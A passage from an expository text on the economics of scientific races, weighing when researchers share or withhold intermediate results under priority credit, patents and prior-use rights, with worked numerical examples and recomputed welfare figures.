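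Heesen acknowledges that real credit may not be proportional to difficulty. Scientists tend to earn credit for a finding's social value, which can differ from how hard it was to reach, and whoever completes the last stage may receive an outsized share.

### Adding the cost of time

Bergstrom and colleagues adapt the argument to scientists who give up other work to join a race and may stay out of any stage, a choice that can change how quickly the problem is solved. With x as the value of a year's ordinary work per unit of ability, they show that scientists will publish immediately if, for each of them and each pair of stages,

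V₁ · r/d₁ − (h/d₂) · (V₂ · r + x · d₂ · h)/(h + r) ≥ 0.

In each term, r counts only the rivals who take part in the stage concerned.

Their example concerns a bacterium that has spread from songbirds to domestic ducks and geese. Two microbiologists, Daniela and Elton, must first sequence genomes to find the mutations responsible and then work out how they act. Daniela has ability 10 and Elton 6, both stages have difficulty 15, and x is 1. The first stage earns 60 and the second 30. Fixed costs are low enough for both scientists to take part in both stages.

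For Daniela, the first term is 60 × 6/15 = 24. The second is (10/15) × (30 × 6 + 15 × 10)/16 = 13.75, so the condition holds with a margin of 10.25. For Elton the terms are 40 and 9.75, which gives a margin of 30.25. His margin is larger because he is slower than Daniela and more likely to lose the first stage by waiting.

The table shows what happens if more of the credit goes to the second stage. The payoffs are for a scientist who has just solved the first stage and whose rival publishes immediately, before paying the second stage's fixed cost.

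| Credit for stages 1 and 2 | Daniela's margin | Daniela's payoff if she publishes | Daniela's payoff if she keeps quiet | Elton's margin | Elton's payoff if he publishes | Elton's payoff if he keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 30 | 10.25 | 69.4 | 50.4 | 30.25 | 65.6 | 31.6 |
| 30 and 60 | −9.25 | 58.1 | 57.4 | 2.75 | 46.9 | 38.7 |
| 10 and 80 | −22.25 | 50.6 | 62.1 | −15.58 | 34.4 | 43.4 |

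If the first stage earns 10 and the second earns 80, the condition fails for both Daniela, the stronger scientist, and Elton, so both would keep quiet. This case is extreme because the work on the first stage costs 15, more than the stage earns, so nobody would start it except to reach the second.

With rewards of 30 and 60, the condition fails for Daniela, yet she still does slightly better by publishing. The condition is sufficient for immediate publication but not necessary. To simplify their proof, Bergstrom and colleagues leave out the working time that a scientist uses up while she keeps quiet, which makes silence look better than it is. Restoring this cost adds h · x to the left side, or 10 for Daniela, and turns her margin of −9.25 into 0.75. The exact condition for two stages is then

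V₁/d₁ ≥ (V₂/d₂ − x) · h/(h + r).

The correction also reverses one of the paper's conclusions. Bergstrom and colleagues say that scientists are more likely to publish when their time is less valuable. Under the exact condition, publishing is more attractive when their time is more valuable (a higher x), because sharing the first stage shortens the race and frees everyone for other work sooner.

### Whether sharing needs a social contract

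Merton used the term "communist norm" for the expectation that scientists share their findings. Under this norm, a discovery belongs to the whole community, and its discoverer may claim only recognition. Philosophers disagree about whether scientists would share without such a norm.

*Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract* (Strevens, 2017) argues that the priority rule gives competing research programmes a powerful reason not to share, because the first to reach the goal takes all the credit. But sharing would bring the goal closer, and mathematical models suggest that every programme could benefit if all of them shared. Self-interested scientists might therefore all be willing to sign a contract that required sharing.

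As Heesen points out, this account treats sharing as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each gains by defecting. The stages in the last row of the table can produce one. Suppose two scientists, each with ability 8, are about to start the first stage, and there are no fixed costs. If both will publish the stage immediately, each expects a payoff of 30. If neither will, each expects 26.3. If only one will, that scientist expects 20.6 and the other expects 35.6. Each therefore keeps quiet whatever the other does, though both would benefit from an enforceable agreement to share.

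If the stages earned 60 and 30 instead, both scientists would publish without any agreement. Strevens and Heesen both hold that scientists want credit and that the priority rule distributes it. They differ mainly over whether scientists can claim enough credit before they reach the final goal.

Heesen's and Strevens's models also differ in how scientists gain from sharing. In Heesen's model the project always succeeds and the total credit is fixed, so scientists can't all earn more by agreeing to share. According to Heesen, Strevens's model allows for projects that nobody completes. Sharing then creates extra credit by making success more likely, and everybody gains if the extra is suitably divided. Heesen concedes that this is arguably more realistic. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the gain from sharing comes from time saved.

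A simple contract may not benefit everyone, however. With credits of 10 and 80 and their original abilities, Daniela expects 38.4 if she and Elton both keep quiet but only 37.5 if both share, while Elton's expected payoff rises from 14.6 to 22.5. Daniela would refuse to sign unless Elton compensated her or sharing had some further benefit, such as a better chance that one of them succeeded.

Heesen argues that scientists' disapproval of colleagues who withhold results need not favour the contract view, because it could come from people outside the race who need the results for their own projects. Under Proportional Credit, a scientist who withholds a stage helps her competitors. In the example with one fast scientist and one slow one, the slow one's expected credit rises from 8 to 8.75 when the fast one withholds results. Heesen therefore suggests finding out who complains most. Complaints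 mainly from direct competitors would support Strevens, while complaints mainly from scientists on neighbouring projects would support the credit explanation.

The test works only where credit is roughly proportional. When the last stage earns too much, secrecy hurts competitors in Heesen's model too, so they would have reason to complain even without a contract.

The credit explanation has some historical support. In 1610, Galileo announced an observation of Saturn as an anagram, which established his priority without revealing to rivals what he had seen. Scientists therefore cared about priority well before the first scientific journals appeared in 1665 and helped to establish the norm of open communication. But this order of events fits a contract equally well, since scientists who didn't care about priority would never have needed one. Heesen also shows that scientists can arrive at sharing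 without sophisticated reasoning. If each of them occasionally tries a different policy and keeps it when it earns more credit, then under Proportional Credit they will eventually all share almost all the time.

### Results too small to publish

Much of what would help a rival, such as raw data or the details of an experimental method, is too slight for a journal article. Suppose two equally able scientists face two equally difficult stages, and the first yields only a dataset that earns no credit while the second earns 16 units of credit. If the scientist who finishes the first stage releases the dataset, she has an even chance of winning the second stage and expects 8. If she keeps it, she expects 12. Releasing the dataset would make sense only if it earned her at least 8 units of credit.

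Strevens objects that the credit explanation accounts only for sharing that earns credit, whereas he thinks the communist norm covers everything useful. Heesen answers that scientists are much less likely to share material too small to publish, so a norm this broad may not exist. The credit explanation predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't refute the contract view. Even a contract that everyone had signed would be hardest to enforce for unpublished material, because colleagues can't easily tell that somebody has, for example, an unpublished dataset.

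The contract could at least be simple. According to *Openness Norms in AGI Development*, an essay that applies the debate to artificial intelligence, Strevens prefers a rule that scientists share everything to a rule that they share equal amounts, because they would find it hard to agree on what counts as a unit of information.

Heesen would rather extend credit to smaller contributions. Boyer's model supports this up to a point. If a new journal accepted half-stages for half the credit, scientists should publish those immediately too. But each extra paper takes time to write, review and find, so below some size the effort outweighs the benefit. Boyer also expects scientists to combine a minor result with the next one until together they earn about as much credit as other papers. The minimum size of a publication would then depend on these incentives as well as on what editors will accept.

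### Journals that reward complete stories

Boyer mentions that top journals such as *Science* and *Nature* seem not to accept a result if one of its intermediate steps has already appeared elsewhere. A scientist who publishes the first stage may then lose part of the credit for the second, as well as her lead.

Suppose two equal scientists face two equally difficult stages. Each stage earns 16 when published separately, and a journal gives a bonus of B to whoever publishes both together. A scientist who solves the first stage and publishes it expects 16 + 8 = 24. If she keeps quiet while her rival publishes each stage, she has an even chance of earning 32 + B and otherwise expects 8, which comes to 20 + B/2. She therefore withholds the first stage if B is more than 8, which is only a quarter of what the two stages earn separately.

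The credit explanation fits this case, since it predicts sharing only where stages earn enough on their own. With a bonus of 10, each scientist expects a payoff of 16 before the race if both always publish immediately, but 21 if both wait for the complete story. Self-interested scientists would therefore sign a contract to share only if the time saved, or a better chance of success, was worth more than 5 to each of them. Otherwise they would have more reason to agree on secrecy, and journal editors who wanted them to share would have to accept papers whose first stage was already public.

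## When racers keep an intermediate result secret

Scientists may withhold an intermediate result if disclosing it would earn them too little credit. In Gill's model, the leader hides its best results because they would help the follower most. A racer may also keep a result secret because its rival may be about to give up, because disclosure might show the rival what to do next, or because further work might make the result more valuable.

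### Waiting for the rival to give up

If Bob has come to doubt that the cave symbols are writing, news that Alice has finished her sign list can encourage him to keep working. Choi assumed that Bob would hear the news automatically. If Alice can hide her list, she may prefer to let Bob keep doubting until he drops out of the race.

Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, model a two-stage race between two equally able firms. The first stage may be impossible. Each firm pays c per unit of time while it works on that stage and, if the stage is possible, solves it at rate H. A firm that solves it can publish the solution and collect a reward of p₁, after which both firms start the second stage, or it can keep the solution secret and start the second stage alone. The second stage is certainly possible. Each firm working on it solves it at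 rate μ, and the first to do so receives p₂. If both firms solve the first stage before either publishes, they share p₁ equally. A firm may quit at any time but can't return, and its rival doesn't see it quit.

In this race's only symmetric equilibrium, a firm publishes its first-stage solution if it finds one early and keeps it secret if it finds one later. A firm that hasn't solved the first stage by a certain date quits.

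Consider a firm that succeeds just before that exit date, and let p be the chance that its rival has already succeeded and is hiding the fact. If the rival has succeeded, the two firms are level whatever this one does, and each expects half of both rewards. If the rival hasn't, publishing earns p₁ but keeps the rival in the race, so the firm can expect only half of p₂. By keeping quiet, it lets the rival quit and collects both rewards in full. Its expected payoffs are:

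- if it publishes, (1 − p)(p₁ + p₂/2) + p(p₁ + p₂)/2
- if it keeps quiet, (1 − p)(p₁ + p₂) + p(p₁ + p₂)/2

Keeping quiet is better by (1 − p)p₂/2, half the final prize times the chance that the rival hasn't succeeded. This ignores only the tiny chance that the rival succeeds in the time left.

A firm that succeeds earlier in the race would have to hide its result for longer, and its rival might solve the first stage in the meantime and claim half of p₁. In Song and Zhao's numerical example, there is an 80% chance that the first stage is possible, H is 1 a year, μ is 0.5, c is 0.8, p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0.2. The firms publish any solution they find in about the first five weeks, hide any they find between then and week 15, and quit at week 15 if they still have no solution. By their formulas, a firm that succeeds on the first day has an expected payoff of 1.10 if it publishes and 1.06 if it hides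 the result until the exit date. A firm that succeeds just before the exit date has an expected payoff of 1.02 if it publishes and 1.10 if it doesn't.

In Song and Zhao's model, firms publish early solutions only if p₁H is greater than p₂μ, that is, if the first stage earns more for its difficulty than the second. Two equal scientists racing under the priority rule would publish a first stage that earned only half as much as the firms require. The scientists have more to lose by waiting, because one whose rival publishes first gets no credit for the stage, while a firm in the same position still gets half the reward.

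### When one firm does better than two

Secrecy also affects how long firms keep trying. In the example, a firm with no competitor quits after 36 weeks without success, when its belief that the first stage is possible has fallen from 80% to two-thirds. Two competing firms quit after about 15 weeks each, or 31 weeks of combined work. The chance that somebody solves the first stage is therefore 40% with one firm and 36% with two.

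Each competing firm quits sooner because its rival may already have succeeded in secret. In that case, the firm's own success would earn only half of the rewards, and its work would bring in H(p₁ + p₂)/2, or 0.6 a year on average, less than the 0.8 it costs. If research cost only 0.2 a year, the work would be worthwhile even if the rival had already succeeded, so that possibility would be a reason to continue. Two firms would then have a slightly better chance than one, 76.3% against 76.0%.

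Song and Zhao conclude that a government that badly needs a result should consider giving an expensive project to one firm instead of holding a competition. But they compare the two arrangements only by the chance of eventual success. Two firms work twice as fast as one while both are working, and they reach a 36% chance of success in 15 weeks, compared with 31 weeks for a single firm, so a government in a hurry might still prefer the competition. Compulsory sharing of results would be another remedy in this model, because two firms that could see each other's successes would work exactly as long in total as one firm alone.

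In the published version of the paper, Song and Zhao (2021) also consider unequal firms. They find that a firm with lower costs always gains an information advantage as well, while greater research ability can have the opposite effect.

### Keeping a rival on the wrong path

News of a discovery can also help a rival that won't quit, because the rival learns that its current approach has become a mistake. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) studies two firms that can develop a product with an existing technology or first look for a faster one. In the race for a Covid-19 vaccine, for example, some companies chose viral vectors, which doctors had already used in earlier outbreaks, while others chose messenger RNA, which wasn't yet in practical use.

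Suppose each firm develops the product at a rate of 0.25 a year with the old technology and 1 a year with the new one, and discovers the new technology at a rate of 0.5 a year. The old route takes four years on average. The new route takes three, with two years to discover the technology and one to develop the product, so both firms start by looking for the new technology.

The search is worthwhile only if the rival isn't likely to finish soon. Let λ_L and λ_H be the development rates with the old and new technologies, and μ the discovery rate. A firm should search if its rival will finish at a rate below

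λ* = μ · λ_H · (1/λ_L − 1/μ − 1/λ_H)

and should otherwise develop the product with the old technology. Here λ* is 0.5 × 1 × (4 − 2 − 1) = 0.5.

A rival with the new technology finishes at rate 1, which is above this threshold, so a firm that learns of the rival's discovery should stop searching and use the old technology. If it kept searching, it would have a one in three chance of finding the new technology before the rival finished, and then an even chance of winning, or one in six overall. With the old technology, its chance of winning is one in five.

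If the discoverer says nothing, the other firm keeps searching for a technology its rival already has. Over time it increasingly suspects that its rival has the technology, but it never puts the chance above one-half, because a rival that had it would probably have finished by now. So it never expects its rival to finish at a rate above 0.5, and it has no reason to switch.

### Prior-use rights and the size of the prize

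The discoverer in this model can instead patent the new technology and license it to the other firm, after which both develop the product at rate 1. The licence fee is the most that the other firm would pay, which depends on how well it could do without a licence. Because the patent reveals the discovery, the other firm knows that without a licence it should fall back on the old technology, which limits the fee.

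Secrecy is also risky, because the rival may later make the same discovery and patent it. Many inventors have some protection through a prior-use right, which lets a firm that was already using an invention in secret keep using it after someone else patents it. Kim and Poggi represent the strength of this right by β, the chance that the firm succeeds when it challenges the later patent.

The table gives the discoverer's expected payoff in the example, calculated from their equations, when its rival hasn't yet found the technology but would patent it if it did. All amounts are multiples of a firm's annual research spending.

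| Prize for the finished product | Patent and license | Keep secret, with a certain prior-use right (β = 1) | Keep secret, with no prior-use right (β = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| 30 | 23.8 | 24.2 | 21.1 |

If the prior-use right is certain, a firm that keeps its discovery secret has an 83% chance of winning the prize. Patenting and licensing the discovery brings in the equivalent of 80% of the prize, because the fee has to leave the other firm as well off as it would be with its 20% chance of winning. A licence also saves research costs by shortening the race, but this saving doesn't grow with the prize, while the value of the extra three percentage points from secrecy does. In this example, secrecy is better when the prize is more than 19 times a firm's annual costs.

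With no prior-use right, the discoverer patents no matter how large the prize is, because it might otherwise have to pay for a licence to its own discovery. The same holds for any β up to two-thirds. Above that level, the weaker the right, the larger the prize must be before the discoverer does better by keeping the result secret. If β is 0.8, the prize must be more than 49 times annual costs.

Concealment delays the product, which takes 18 months on average if the discoverer licenses the technology and 22 if both firms conceal their discoveries. Almost all of the difference arises because only one firm has the technology. The other firm's misdirected search adds less than half a month.

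When prior-use rights are strong, progress rises and then falls as the prize grows. A prize below three times annual costs wouldn't cover the cost of even the faster route, so nobody would race. With a moderate prize, firms race and share their discoveries, but with a very large one, they hide what they find. Kim and Poggi take this as a reason to limit both monopoly profits and prior-use rights.

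That advice depends on their assumption that each firm has a fixed amount of effort. A larger prize might also increase firms' spending or attract new competitors, which could easily make up for a four-month delay. Kim and Poggi haven't tested the prediction about prior-use rights, but they suggest comparing industries. Manufacturers can usually document earlier use with prototypes and production records, while software and biotechnology companies may find it harder to prove.

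Kocourek also concluded that a more valuable patent makes firms less willing to announce a breakthrough. But in Kocourek's model, an announcement can discourage a rival that is still at the first stage, so a leader sometimes wants its rival to know. In Kim and Poggi's model, firms never slow down or quit, and news of a discovery only helps them choose a better method. A leader therefore can't use disclosure to discourage its rival, which is the main benefit of disclosure in Gill's model.

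### Waiting until the result is better

In 1856, Charles Darwin learned that the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace had written about how new species appear. Darwin wanted to write a complete account of natural selection, but he also felt pressure to publish a short one quickly. He decided on the short version in 1858, after a parcel from Wallace showed him he might lose priority. The Linnean Society heard papers by both men on 1 July.

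*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2015) models two researchers who each have a breakthrough at a random time, which the other can't observe, and then decide how long to develop the idea before disclosing it. Whoever discloses first takes the whole reward. Another day's work makes the idea more valuable, but the researcher risks losing it all if her rival discloses that day. She should therefore wait until the idea's daily percentage growth in value is no higher than the chance that her rival discloses that day.

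*Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2016) applies similar reasoning to any number of firms racing for a patent. Suppose an invention is worth 100(1 − e^(−t)) if its owner patents it t years after the breakthrough, so its value rises quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose also that each rival has a breakthrough at a rate of 0.5 a year and that the interest rate is 5%. A firm with no rivals would wait three years and patent an invention worth 95. With one rival, it would wait a year and patent an invention worth 65. With three rivals, it would wait six months and patent an invention worth 39.

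The protein structures Hill and Stein studied fit this pattern, since the projects with the most competition finished sooner and were of lower quality. Bobtcheff and colleagues add that the pressure can change over time. If a field grows and breakthroughs become more frequent, researchers let later ideas mature less before publishing them. If better tools let an idea keep improving for longer, researchers have more reason to wait.

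They also find that the more efficient of two unequal researchers always waits longer. She has breakthroughs more often than her rival, so she is less likely to lose the race while she improves her idea. In the models of credit for separate stages, able scientists also had more reason to wait, but they used the time to get ahead on the next stage.

### Whether stronger patents bring results out sooner

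Economists have usually worried that inventors keep their work secret for too long. Hopenhayn and Squintani warn that fear of losing the race can also make inventors patent too soon. Alexander Graham Bell, for example, knew that others were filing applications for a telephone, and hurried to apply for a patent before his invention was finished.

Firms can also wait too long. A firm that delays its patent ignores the money its rivals spend while the race continues. It may also ignore the benefit to later inventors who would build on its work, especially if it doesn't expect to take part in the next race. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that patents come too early when there are many competitors and the same firms return for each new race, and too late when there are few competitors and firms often drop out between races.

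Stronger patent protection can make a firm file earlier or later. A patent that secures a larger share of an invention's value gives the firm more reason to file now, but it also makes further improvements worth more. In the example with one rival, if research costs 10 a year, a firm that could keep half of its invention's value would file 8.7 months after its breakthrough, while one that could keep all of it would wait 10.4 months. If research instead costs nothing but the firm must pay 10 to get the invention ready for a patent, stronger protection would shorten the wait from 15.1 months to 13.7.

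Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted a model of repeated races to American seed breeding in the late 1980s. They estimated that firms patented new seeds too early and that the best research period would have been 43% longer. Weakening patents until the industry could support only two of its four firms would have raised welfare by 46%. If all four firms had stayed, weaker patents would have raised it by only 5%, so most of the benefit would have come from having fewer competitors. These figures are uncertain because Hopenhayn and Squintani had to use firms' research times and returns to infer how quickly further research improved a seed.

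### Why the timing is reversed

In Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, researchers hide a breakthrough while it is new and disclose it once it has matured. In Song and Zhao's model, firms disclose breakthroughs made early in the race and keep later ones secret. These findings are compatible because the first concerns the time since the breakthrough, while the second concerns how long the race had lasted when the breakthrough occurred.

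The rewards for waiting also differ. In Song and Zhao's model, the solution to the first stage never becomes more valuable, so a firm hides it only when its rival is close to quitting. In Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, the rival never quits and disclosure ends the race, so a researcher has no second stage in which to use a head start. She waits only because her result is improving.

A real laboratory could have both motives. If it makes a breakthrough late in a long race and says nothing for six months, it might be checking the result or waiting for a discouraged competitor to close its project. Looking at what happened just before it published would make the two motives easier to tell apart. If it published soon after a competitor left, it was probably waiting for that. If it published when a new competitor appeared, it was more likely to have been improving the result and decided that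 waiting longer was too risky.

### When results take time to arrive

Racers can be ignorant of each other's progress even when nobody keeps secrets, because experiments take time. A new drug typically takes more than seven years to get from its first human trial to approval. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, model a succession of investors who each decide how much to put into a project that may be impossible. Everyone can see every investment and result, but each result arrives after a lag. An investor therefore has to consider whether an experiment already under way will succeed before hers does.

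Klein and colleagues use the search for planets outside the solar system as an example. A student who joined the search in the early 1980s could be fairly hopeful but faced many competitors. By the time Didier Queloz began his doctorate in 1992, a decade of failure had made the search look less promising but had also driven many competitors away. He and his supervisor, Michel Mayor, announced their discovery of a planet in 1995 and later shared a Nobel Prize for it.

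When the lag is long, this trade-off can make investment stop and start. In one of the paper's examples, results take a year, success is worth 1, and investing at the full rate costs 0.2 a year. If the project is possible, full investment produces successes at a rate of 0.7 a year. Investors who think there is a 40% chance that the project is possible invest fully for nearly six months and then stop, because too many experiments are already under way. The first results arrive after a year. Each failure makes investors more pessimistic but also removes a competitor, so investment resumes at 40% of its original level. The cycle repeats every year at lower and lower levels. Investors who start out 90% sure invest fully for 3.7 years and then gradually invest less, without pausing.

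A lull in a field is weak evidence that everyone there has given up, because a firm may be hiding a solution. In Song and Zhao's model, quitting is final, so a firm can safely hide its solution until its competitors quit. If they might return after a pause, the firm would have to keep its secret for longer, with a greater risk that one of them would solve the same stage.

Klein and colleagues also compare the race with what a single funding agency would do. The racing investors invest the same total amount as the agency would, whereas Song and Zhao's competitors may give up too early. But the investors spend too much of the money at the start. An agency would hold some back until it had seen the first results, to avoid paying for experiments that those results might make unnecessary. More openness wouldn't correct this, because the investors already see every result as soon as it exists.

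## Whether sharing speeds progress when scientists can stay out

Secrecy makes racers repeat work that others have already finished. Economists therefore usually favour Open Science, the norm of publishing each intermediate result as soon as it is found. David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”*, argues that openness lets other researchers check findings quickly, reduces duplicated effort, and gives results to people who may have expertise, imagination or equipment that the discoverer lacks.

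When the set of racers is fixed, the time saved by sharing is easy to calculate. Daniela and Elton, the microbiologists with abilities 10 and 6, face two stages of difficulty 15. Between them they solve a stage every 15/16 of a year on average. If they share results, they need two solutions to finish the project, which take 1.88 years on average. If they don't, there is a 2 × 10/16 × 6/16 = 47% chance that the second solution only repeats the first, because one scientist solves stage one and then the other solves it too. They then need a third solution to finish. Without sharing, they therefore need 2.47 solutions on average, and the project takes an average of 2.31 years.

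Some recent evidence from competitions is consistent with this. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) reports about 2.3 times as many record-setting results in phases with disclosure as in equally long phases without it. The paper attributes the difference to chains of small improvements, so the best solution did not necessarily improve 2.3 times as fast.

The calculation for Daniela and Elton assumes that both take part whatever the rules are. In *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants*, Lampert, Meir and Teodorescu (2025) set out the opposing argument that people have more reason to look for a first discovery if they alone can build on it. Bergstrom and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even when discoverers receive full credit for what they share. Sharing divides one large prize into smaller ones, and some may be too small to attract every scientist who would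 have raced for the whole prize.

### Who joins a race

As in the decipherment race, a scientist with ability hᵢ who joins expects to gain

V·hᵢ/H − x·hᵢ·d/H − F.

She joins if the total isn't negative, which means (V − x·d)·hᵢ/H must be at least F. Here V is the prize, x·d is the cost of everybody's working time, hᵢ/H is her share of total ability, and F is her entry cost.

This rule can allow more than one equilibrium, as it does when either Bob or Carol could join Alice. Bergstrom and colleagues then choose between the equilibria using risk dominance, which favours the one in which players would lose the most by making a mistake. If the scholars expect Alice and Bob to race, Bob loses 1 by wrongly staying out and Carol loses 0.84 by wrongly joining. If they expect Alice and Carol to race, Carol loses only 0.29 by staying out and Bob only 0.05 by joining. Risk dominance therefore favours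 the equilibrium in which Alice and Bob race.

In general, the model predicts that scientists join in order of ability until the next one would expect a loss. But this prediction relies on risk dominance, which is an assumption about how people coordinate. If Carol bought her equipment first and told everyone, Bob might reasonably stay out.

### Too many racers or too few

Suppose a solution brings society a benefit of B a year from then on, society discounts the future at rate r, and society's costs are the same as the scientists'. If n scientists take part, expected welfare is

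W = (B/r − x·d)·H/(H + d·r) − n·F.

The permanent benefit is worth B/r on the day it begins, and multiplying by H/(H + d·r) discounts this value for the expected wait. Each extra scientist costs F but shortens the wait by less than the one before, so there is a best number of racers.

The comparison with the scientists' own choices is simplest without discounting. An extra scientist then adds B times the time saved, less F. The cost of working time drops out, because a larger group works for a proportionately shorter time. (The paper's formula for this case omits a division by the two groups' abilities, but none of its later results depend on it.)

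Bob's entry to the decipherment race saves two months at a cost of 4, so it benefits society if an answer is worth at least 24 a year. Carol's entry would cost the same but save only 26 days, so it would benefit society only if an answer were worth at least 57 a year. Alice and Bob enter whatever an answer is worth to society, because their decisions depend on the prize of 20. There is therefore one scholar too many if an answer is worth less than 24 a year, the right number if it is worth between 24 and 57, and one too few if it is worth more than 57.

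Over-entry occurs because part of a newcomer's expected prize is taken from the other racers. Bob, for example, has a one in three chance of the credit, even though Alice would probably have solved the problem soon without him. Under-entry occurs because a newcomer ignores how much everyone else would gain from an earlier answer. A problem that is urgent for the public but carries ordinary academic credit will tend to attract too few scientists, while a fashionable problem with little practical value will tend to attract too many.

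### How sharing can delay the solution

When a project has stages, scientists who share results can decide at each stage whether to enter. In this example, the microbiologists' two stages again earn 60 and 30, with x = 1, and entry costs 1 for the first stage and 6 for the second.

Elton joins the first stage, where he expects (60 − 15) × 6/16 − 1 = 15.9. If he also joined the second, he would expect (30 − 15) × 6/16 − 6 = −0.375, so he leaves once either scientist publishes the first result. Daniela continues alone and expects 9 from the second stage. The first stage takes 0.94 years and the second takes 1.5, for a total of 2.44 years.

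Now suppose that scientists can publish only the complete solution. Each must pay 7 at the start to compete for a single prize of 90. Elton has a 31.6% chance of winning and expects a net gain of 7.6, so he joins. He also has no reason to quit partway, because even if he learned that Daniela had finished the first stage before him, he would expect to gain 4.9 by continuing. So both scientists stay until the end, and the solution takes 2.31 years.

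Secrecy is about six weeks faster than sharing here. Duplicated work under secrecy delays the solution by 0.44 years, but Elton's departure under sharing delays it by 0.56 years. If he stayed, sharing would be the fastest arrangement, at 1.88 years.

Both scientists nevertheless prefer sharing. Daniela expects 36.1 from the whole project if they share and 31.4 if they don't, while Elton expects 15.9 and 7.6. Both would therefore sign a contract to share, even though sharing would make the public wait longer.

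### How special the example is

If the second stage earned 31 units of credit instead of 30, Elton would expect to break even. Bergstrom and colleagues assume that an indifferent scientist takes part, so Elton would stay, and sharing would become the fastest arrangement. The extra unit, about 1% of the total credit, would cut the expected time under sharing from 2.44 years to 1.88. Bergstrom and colleagues note that lowering the second entry cost from 6 to 5 would have the same effect.

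When the second stage earns at least 21 but less than 31, Daniela continues alone, so secrecy is faster. Below 21, the second stage isn't worth even Daniela's time. If it earned 20, the first scientist to finish stage one would publish and collect 60, and then nobody would complete the project. Under secrecy, both would still race for the combined prize of 80. An abandoned project is more worrying than a six-week delay, but Bergstrom and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

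Whether secrecy is faster also depends on the scientists' relative abilities. When the stages are equally difficult and the weaker of two scientists would skip the second, secrecy is faster only if the stronger scientist's share of their combined ability, q, is less than about 71% (2q² < 1). Daniela's share is 62.5%, so secrecy is faster. If it were 80%, sharing would be faster, because avoiding duplication would save more time than Elton's departure would lose.

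Sharing can also attract a scientist who would otherwise stay away. In the talk *Why scientists chase big problems (and why it matters)*, Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016) imagine a disease that strikes golfers in Louisiana. A team from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has ability 12 and a team from Louisiana State University has ability 5. The research has two stages, finding the disease's cause and then its source. Each stage earns 30 and has difficulty 15. Entry costs 4 for the first stage and 8 for the second.

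If the teams can publish the first stage separately, the university joins the work on that stage, expecting a gain of 0.4, and leaves the second to the CDC. The solution takes 2.13 years. If only a complete solution counts, the university stays out because it would expect to lose about 10, and the CDC takes 2.5 years alone. Sharing speeds progress here because the weaker team can join only the stage from which it expects to gain.

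Whether sharing raises or lowers participation therefore depends on how rewards and costs are distributed. When the two stages come as a package, Elton's first stage pays well enough that he also takes on an unattractive second one. The university's first stage barely covers its costs, so it stays out if the package includes an expensive second stage.

### Recomputing the welfare figures

Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that sharing also lowers welfare in the microbiologists' case. They assume that the complete solution is worth 100 a year to society, that society gains nothing until both stages are solved, and that the discount rate is 0.5, so a benefit due in a year counts for 61% of its value. The paper reports welfare of 51.03 with sharing and 55.28 without. But its parameters give about 53.8 with sharing and 45.5 without, which reverses the ranking.

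With sharing, the steps are:

- A permanent benefit of 100 a year is worth 100/0.5 = 200 when it starts. Waiting for both scientists to solve stage one multiplies this by 16/(16 + 7.5) = 0.681, and waiting for Daniela to solve stage two multiplies it by 10/(10 + 7.5) = 0.571. The expected benefit is 77.8.
- During stage one the scientists give up other work worth 16 a year, with a present value of 16 × (1 − 0.681)/0.5 = 10.2. Daniela's work on stage two costs 8.6 as valued when that stage begins, which is 8.6 × 0.681 = 5.8 at the start of the project.
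- Two entries to stage one and one to stage two cost 8.

Welfare is then 77.8 − 10.2 − 5.8 − 8, or 53.8. The paper's 51.03 comes from subtracting 8.57 for Daniela's work on stage two without discounting it back to the start. Discounting the second entry cost as well, since Daniela pays it only when stage two begins, raises welfare to 55.7.

Without sharing, the project ends after two solutions 53% of the time and after three the other 47%. Discounting for the wait multiplies the benefit by 0.531 × 0.681² + 0.469 × 0.681³ = 0.394, reducing it to 78.8. Both scientists work until the end, at a combined cost of 16 × (1 − 0.394)/0.5 = 19.4, and each pays 7 to enter, which leaves 45.5. The paper doesn't show the calculation behind its figure of 55.28.

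| Present value at the start of the project | Sharing, Elton skips stage two | No sharing, both stay | Sharing, both stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to society | 77.8 | 78.8 | 92.7 |
| Cost of working time | 16.0 | 19.4 | 17.2 |
| Entry costs, undiscounted | 8.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Welfare | 53.8 | 45.5 | 61.5 |
| Expected years to a solution | 2.44 | 2.31 | 1.88 |

The entries are rounded, so the columns may not add up exactly. Secrecy adds only 1.0 to benefits but 9.3 to costs. Part of that added cost arises because secretive scientists must pay both entry costs at the start. But even if they could delay paying for stage two until they reached it, welfare would be 52.1 without sharing, compared with 55.7 with it.

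The 2016 talk used the same abilities, rewards and costs in a story about a collapsing halibut fishery. It reported welfare of 122.94 with sharing and 126.98 without, but did not state a discount rate. If the scientists pay all entry costs at the start and the benefit is 100 a year, no discount rate makes welfare higher without sharing. Even with no discounting, the earlier solution is worth 12.3, which is less than the additional costs of 13.0.

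Secrecy is better for society if the solution is valuable enough. At the paper's discount rate, the benefit would have to exceed roughly 900 a year, or 1,100 if the second entry cost is discounted under sharing. The threshold is so high because an impatient society cares most about very early solutions, and sharing is slightly more likely to produce one. The chance of finishing within a year is 20.4% with sharing and 19.7% without. Secrecy's advantage is that it makes long delays less likely. The chance that the project is still unfinished after five years is 6.3% under secrecy and 8.7% under sharing.

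A more patient society would give those delays more weight. At a discount rate of 5%, secrecy would produce higher welfare if the solution were worth more than about 135 a year. The correction therefore refutes the welfare ranking in the paper's example, but sharing could still lower welfare in other cases. For example, if the second stage earned only 20 and nobody attempted it, society would pay 12.2 for the first stage under sharing and receive nothing, while secrecy would still yield 45.5.

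The example also favours secrecy by assuming that knowing which mutations are responsible has no practical use by itself. If it did, for instance in testing flocks, sharing would make that use possible while Daniela was still working on stage two. Without discounting, that benefit would make up for the later solution if it were worth just over 8% as much per year as the complete answer.

### Keeping weaker scientists in the race

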